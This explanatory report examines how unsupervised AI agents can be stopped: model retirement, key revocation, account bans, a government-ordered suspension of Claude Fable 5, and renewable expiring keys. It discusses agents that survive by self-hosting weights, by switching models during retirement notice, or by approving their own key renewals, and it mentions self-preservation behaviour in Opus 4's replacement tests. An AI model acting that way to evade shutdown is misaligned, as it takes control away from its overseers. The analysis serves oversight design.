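The most capable open-weight models need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), according to *Kimi K3*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a program for running models. In July 2026, the cloud company Hyperstack ran it on 32 Nvidia H100 chips, which it rents out for a total of $64 an hour. The smaller models in the Palisade study are far cheaper to run.

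| Model | Rented chips | Cost per hour | Cost for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 A100 | $1–2 | $720–1,440 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 H100s | $5–8 | $3,600–5,760 |
| Kimi K3 | 32 H100s | $64 | $46,080 |

A provider API charges for the tokens an agent uses, but a rented machine costs the same whether the agent is busy or idle. An agent that spends $1 a day on a hosted model can run for 120 days on $120. The same amount would pay for two and a half to five days of continuous rental on a machine that can run Qwen3.6-27B, or less than two hours on one that can run Kimi K3.

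The agent could save money by renting the machine only when it has work to do. At one hour a day, $120 would pay for 60 to 120 days of Qwen3.6-27B. But something would have to start the machine, load the model and shut the machine down each time, and a script that failed to shut it down could use up the money within a week.

Someone who buys the hardware doesn't have to pay rent for it. Qwen3.6-27B is small enough to run on a high-end home graphics card, and Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models of that size catch up with the best proprietary models within a year. An agent on a home computer needs only electricity and, for most tasks, an internet connection. No provider can retire its model or ban the agent. It could easily outlast every hosted model now on sale if the computer keeps working and nobody switches it off.

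The agent also has no support from the provider's engineers. If its own copy of the model crashes overnight and no supervisor program restarts it, the agent stops, even though its weights are intact on the disk.

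## How does scheduled retirement differ from cutting an agent off?

An agent on a hosted model can lose access to it through scheduled retirement or revocation, unlike an agent that runs its own copy. Revocation deliberately cuts off a particular user, key, account or model.

A retirement applies to every user of a model, whatever their agents are doing. Disabling an agent's key or closing its account first requires somebody to notice the agent and decide to stop it. A provider can also withdraw a whole model early, which works like a retirement without the advance notice.

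| | Scheduled retirement | Disabling a key or closing an account | Withdrawing a model early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | The provider, once for the whole model | The provider or the account's owner | The provider, sometimes under a government order |
| Does someone have to find the agent first? | No | Yes | No, but someone has to see a problem with the model |
| Speed | Usually weeks or months after the announcement | Can be immediate, but finding the agent may take weeks | Hours, for Claude Fable 5 |
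| Warning | Usually 60 days to six months, sometimes less | Often none | Little or none |
| Who else loses access | Every user of the model on that platform | Every program on the same key or account | Every user of the model |
| Ways back | A newer model, or another platform that still has the old one | Another key, account or provider | A different model, or the same one if it returns |

### Disabling a key

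In July 2025, Microsoft's incident-response team found a malicious program that communicated with its attackers through OpenAI's Assistants API. According to Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025), the attackers left encrypted commands in an OpenAI account. The program collected them with a key stored in its settings, ran them on the victim's computer and posted the results back. Microsoft told OpenAI, which disabled the key and the account.

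SesameOp relied on a provider as an AI agent does, though it wasn't an agent because it never used a model to make decisions. It also faced a scheduled end, since OpenAI planned to shut down the Assistants API in August 2026. But OpenAI had already disabled the key by the time Microsoft published its findings, about nine months before the planned shutdown.

Finding the program took the longest. The attackers had been inside the victim's network for several months before Microsoft's investigators arrived. They came because of the break-in, not because anyone had spotted odd traffic at OpenAI.

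An owner can disable a key too, and this is probably the easiest way to stop a forgotten agent once somebody remembers it. If several programs share the key, disabling it stops them all.

### Closing an account

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, about one for every ten appeals. If Anthropic bans an unsupervised agent's account by mistake, the ban will probably stand, because nobody is there to appeal.

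According to its *Threat Intelligence* page, Anthropic finds suspicious accounts through detection software, its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators then work out what the user was doing, and Anthropic bans the accounts involved.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Chinese-speaking espionage group set up 13 agents to collect material from websites on a schedule, including public US military pages. The group's automated search for software flaws also kept running while its members were away. They came back to use the results, so these agents had supervisors, but closing an account would work just as well on an agent whose owner never came back.

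OpenAI publishes similar cases. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a network of Russian origin. The accounts had translated and written material for social media.

Detection can take a while when the user hides behind somebody else's account. In one case from Anthropic's misuse report, criminals stole a company's API key and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. In another, a French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys. The activist's software rotated between the keys so that its requests blended in with the real owners' requests.

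Banned users also come back. Anthropic says operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. When Anthropic banned those accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool of accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions a repeat offender, probably of Russian origin, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. Losing ChatGPT would have disrupted only part of that group's operation.

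A neglected agent is much easier to cut off for good, since it usually has one key and no spare accounts, but providers are unlikely to investigate it. For example, an agent that sorts invoices for a department that closed last year breaks no rule, so a provider looking for hackers and fraudsters has no reason to stop it.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its newest model three days after releasing it. The US Commerce Department had placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and on Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that Anthropic offered only to selected partners.

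| Date (US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past some of the model's safeguards |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic received the government's directive |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lost access to Fable 5 |
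| 26 June | The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifted the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 |

Users lost the model less than five hours after the directive arrived on 12 June. The arrival time comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the other times that day come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

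Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported on 30 June that the Trump administration had lifted the controls, 18 days after Anthropic pulled the model. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported the next day that Anthropic had restored access worldwide. Anthropic promised only that it would restore access on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as quickly as possible.

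Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, explain that the order required Anthropic to get US permission before giving any foreign national access, wherever that person was. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Even American companies' agents lost access to Fable 5, though Anthropic's other models kept working.

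People still disagree about whether the order was justified. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the government acted reluctantly after Anthropic's chief executive refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Nolan, 2026, *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*). Anthropic said Amazon's technique exposed only routine defensive work. It later reported that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Before the government lifted the controls, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time.

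Nolan calls this the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. It is therefore weak evidence of how often this will happen, but it shows that a hosted model can become unavailable in an evening, even when its provider wants to keep it running.

On 15 June, three days after the US government suspended Fable 5, Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 as scheduled, with about 60 days' notice. The developer newsletter *Fable 5 launched, then the US government suspended it* (Claude Marketplaces, 2026) reports that API requests returned errors in both cases. Old scaffolds would have had trouble distinguishing the two events.

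An agent that used Fable 5 and kept trying every 30 minutes would have failed about 900 times during the suspension, then started working again on 1 July without anyone's help. An agent using Sonnet 4 on the same timer would still be failing.

The returning agent might also have had some requests handled differently. Anthropic warned that the new filter would flag harmless coding and debugging work more often, and said that blocked requests would go to Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

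National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for overlooked agents by checking aliases, routing rules and fallback lists for anything that still pointed to the suspended models. Under the order, a system that automatically passed a foreign employee's requests to Fable 5 could have put the company in breach. A company would not run that check for an agent it had forgotten it owned.

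### Does retirement work as a safety measure?

An advantage of retirement is that the provider doesn't need to know the agent exists. Suppose 1,000 forgotten agents call Claude Opus 4.5 and have no fallback list. On 22 January 2027 they will all lose their model, without Anthropic having to find any of them. To revoke their access individually, somebody would have to identify each one, even though most are doing nothing suspicious.

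Retirement also affects agents that hide well. The activist who mixed requests in with other people's traffic would have lost access to a retired model when the real owners of the keys did. But the stolen keys would still have worked for newer models, so the activist could have continued by changing the model ID.

Retirement dates depend mainly on cost and capacity and have little to do with how dangerous an agent is. A harmful agent on a new model may therefore keep running for a year or more, even if a harmless one on an old model stops next week.

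Waiting for a model's retirement can give a faulty agent time to do more damage. An agent that started on Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1 June 2026 had 182 days before Anthropic retired the model. If it wrongly deleted one customer record a day, it would have deleted 182 by then. An owner who noticed the problem in the first week and disabled the key would have limited the loss to seven records.

Automatic routing can cancel the effect altogether, because the agent keeps getting answers from a newer model.

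Perhaps the most serious problem with scheduled retirement is that it is least effective against capable agents that are trying to keep going, which are the ones a safety measure most needs to stop. An agent that can edit its own settings can use the notice period to switch to another model, while a simple agent that nobody has prepared stops when its model is retired. Revocation is better suited to capable agents because it can come without warning, although the people behind them may have other accounts.

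Claude Opus 4's behaviour in Anthropic's replacement tests suggests that retirement might even create some risk. Anthropic says that deprecating models has downsides for users and researchers and may also pose risks to AI safety.

A retirement also stops useful agents. Every customer has to move to a new model, including the great majority whose agents were working properly. That would be a lot of disruption just to stop a few bad agents, but providers retire models for other reasons anyway, so stopping forgotten agents causes no extra disruption.

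### Claude Opus 3 after its retirement

Claude Opus 3 has stayed in use since its retirement in January 2026, and Anthropic says it intends to grant API access liberally to developers who apply.

Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because users and researchers were fond of its character. The company was also trying out ways to act on models' stated preferences. Staff interviewed Opus 3 about its preferences before retiring it, and it expressed an interest in continuing to write about subjects it cared about. Anthropic gave it a newsletter and planned to publish an essay each week for at least three months. Staff review and post each essay, so people supervise this use of a retired model.

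The exception wouldn't have kept an agent running if it was already unsupervised in January, because someone has to apply for access. But a developer could have applied, connected an agent to Opus 3 and then forgotten about it. Anthropic's announcement gives no end date for this access, so that agent has no scheduled retirement and could easily outlast agents on models released two years later.

Anthropic hasn't promised to do the same for other models. It says keeping every model available would be ideal, but it can't afford to. If serving old models becomes much cheaper, providers might retire fewer of them, and forgotten agents would run longer.

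### Keys that expire unless someone renews them

A provider could limit forgotten agents more directly by putting the end date on an agent's access instead of on its model. For example, each API key could expire after 90 days unless a named person confirmed that the agent was still needed. The agent would then stop because nobody was looking after it, whatever model it used.

A key that must be renewed every 90 days would usually stop a forgotten agent much sooner than a model retirement would. If an owner forgets an agent at a random point in the 90-day cycle, the key has 45 days left on average and never more than 90. A forgotten agent on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about seven months left on average before the model's retirement. Key expiry would also still stop an agent whose requests were automatically routed to a new model, because those requests would need a valid key too.

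Providers already let some kinds of access lapse after inactivity, as AWS does after 15 days. Since July 2026, OpenAI has stopped organisations from starting new fine-tuning jobs if they haven't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. But these rules depend on usage, and a forgotten agent that runs every night counts as active use, so a renewal rule would have to require a response from a person.

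A company with 500 agents on 90-day keys would have to handle about 2,000 renewal requests a year, or eight every working day. Anyone reviewing that many would probably approve most of them without looking, including those for forgotten agents. The company could give low-risk agents longer keys, but someone would first have to work out which agents were low-risk.

Requiring renewal would also stop some agents that people need. If the only person who can renew a hospital's scheduling agent is on leave when the key expires, the agent stops even though the staff rely on it every day. A second approver and several reminders would help, but they would also make it easier for a company to keep renewing an agent that nobody really checks.

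A 90-day expiry gives only limited protection against theft, because a stolen key would have 45 days left on average, and the criminals in Anthropic's report used theirs for only about three weeks. A one-day key would be far less useful to a thief. But nobody will approve an agent every morning, so software would have to renew the key automatically, and the agent could then run for years without a person's approval. A company could combine the two by having software replace the key each day and a person renew the software's permission every 90 days.

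Skilled attackers can also get around expiry. Anthropic found that criminals who broke into companies created new keys in their victims' accounts to keep access after the victims replaced the old ones. A renewal rule would help here only if creating a new key also required a person's approval.

An agent might do the same thing with its owner's account, or it might approve its own renewal. Many agents can read and answer email, so an agent could click a renewal link that the provider sends to the owner's mailbox. The approval would have to depend on something the agent can't reach, such as a physical security key in the owner's desk drawer.
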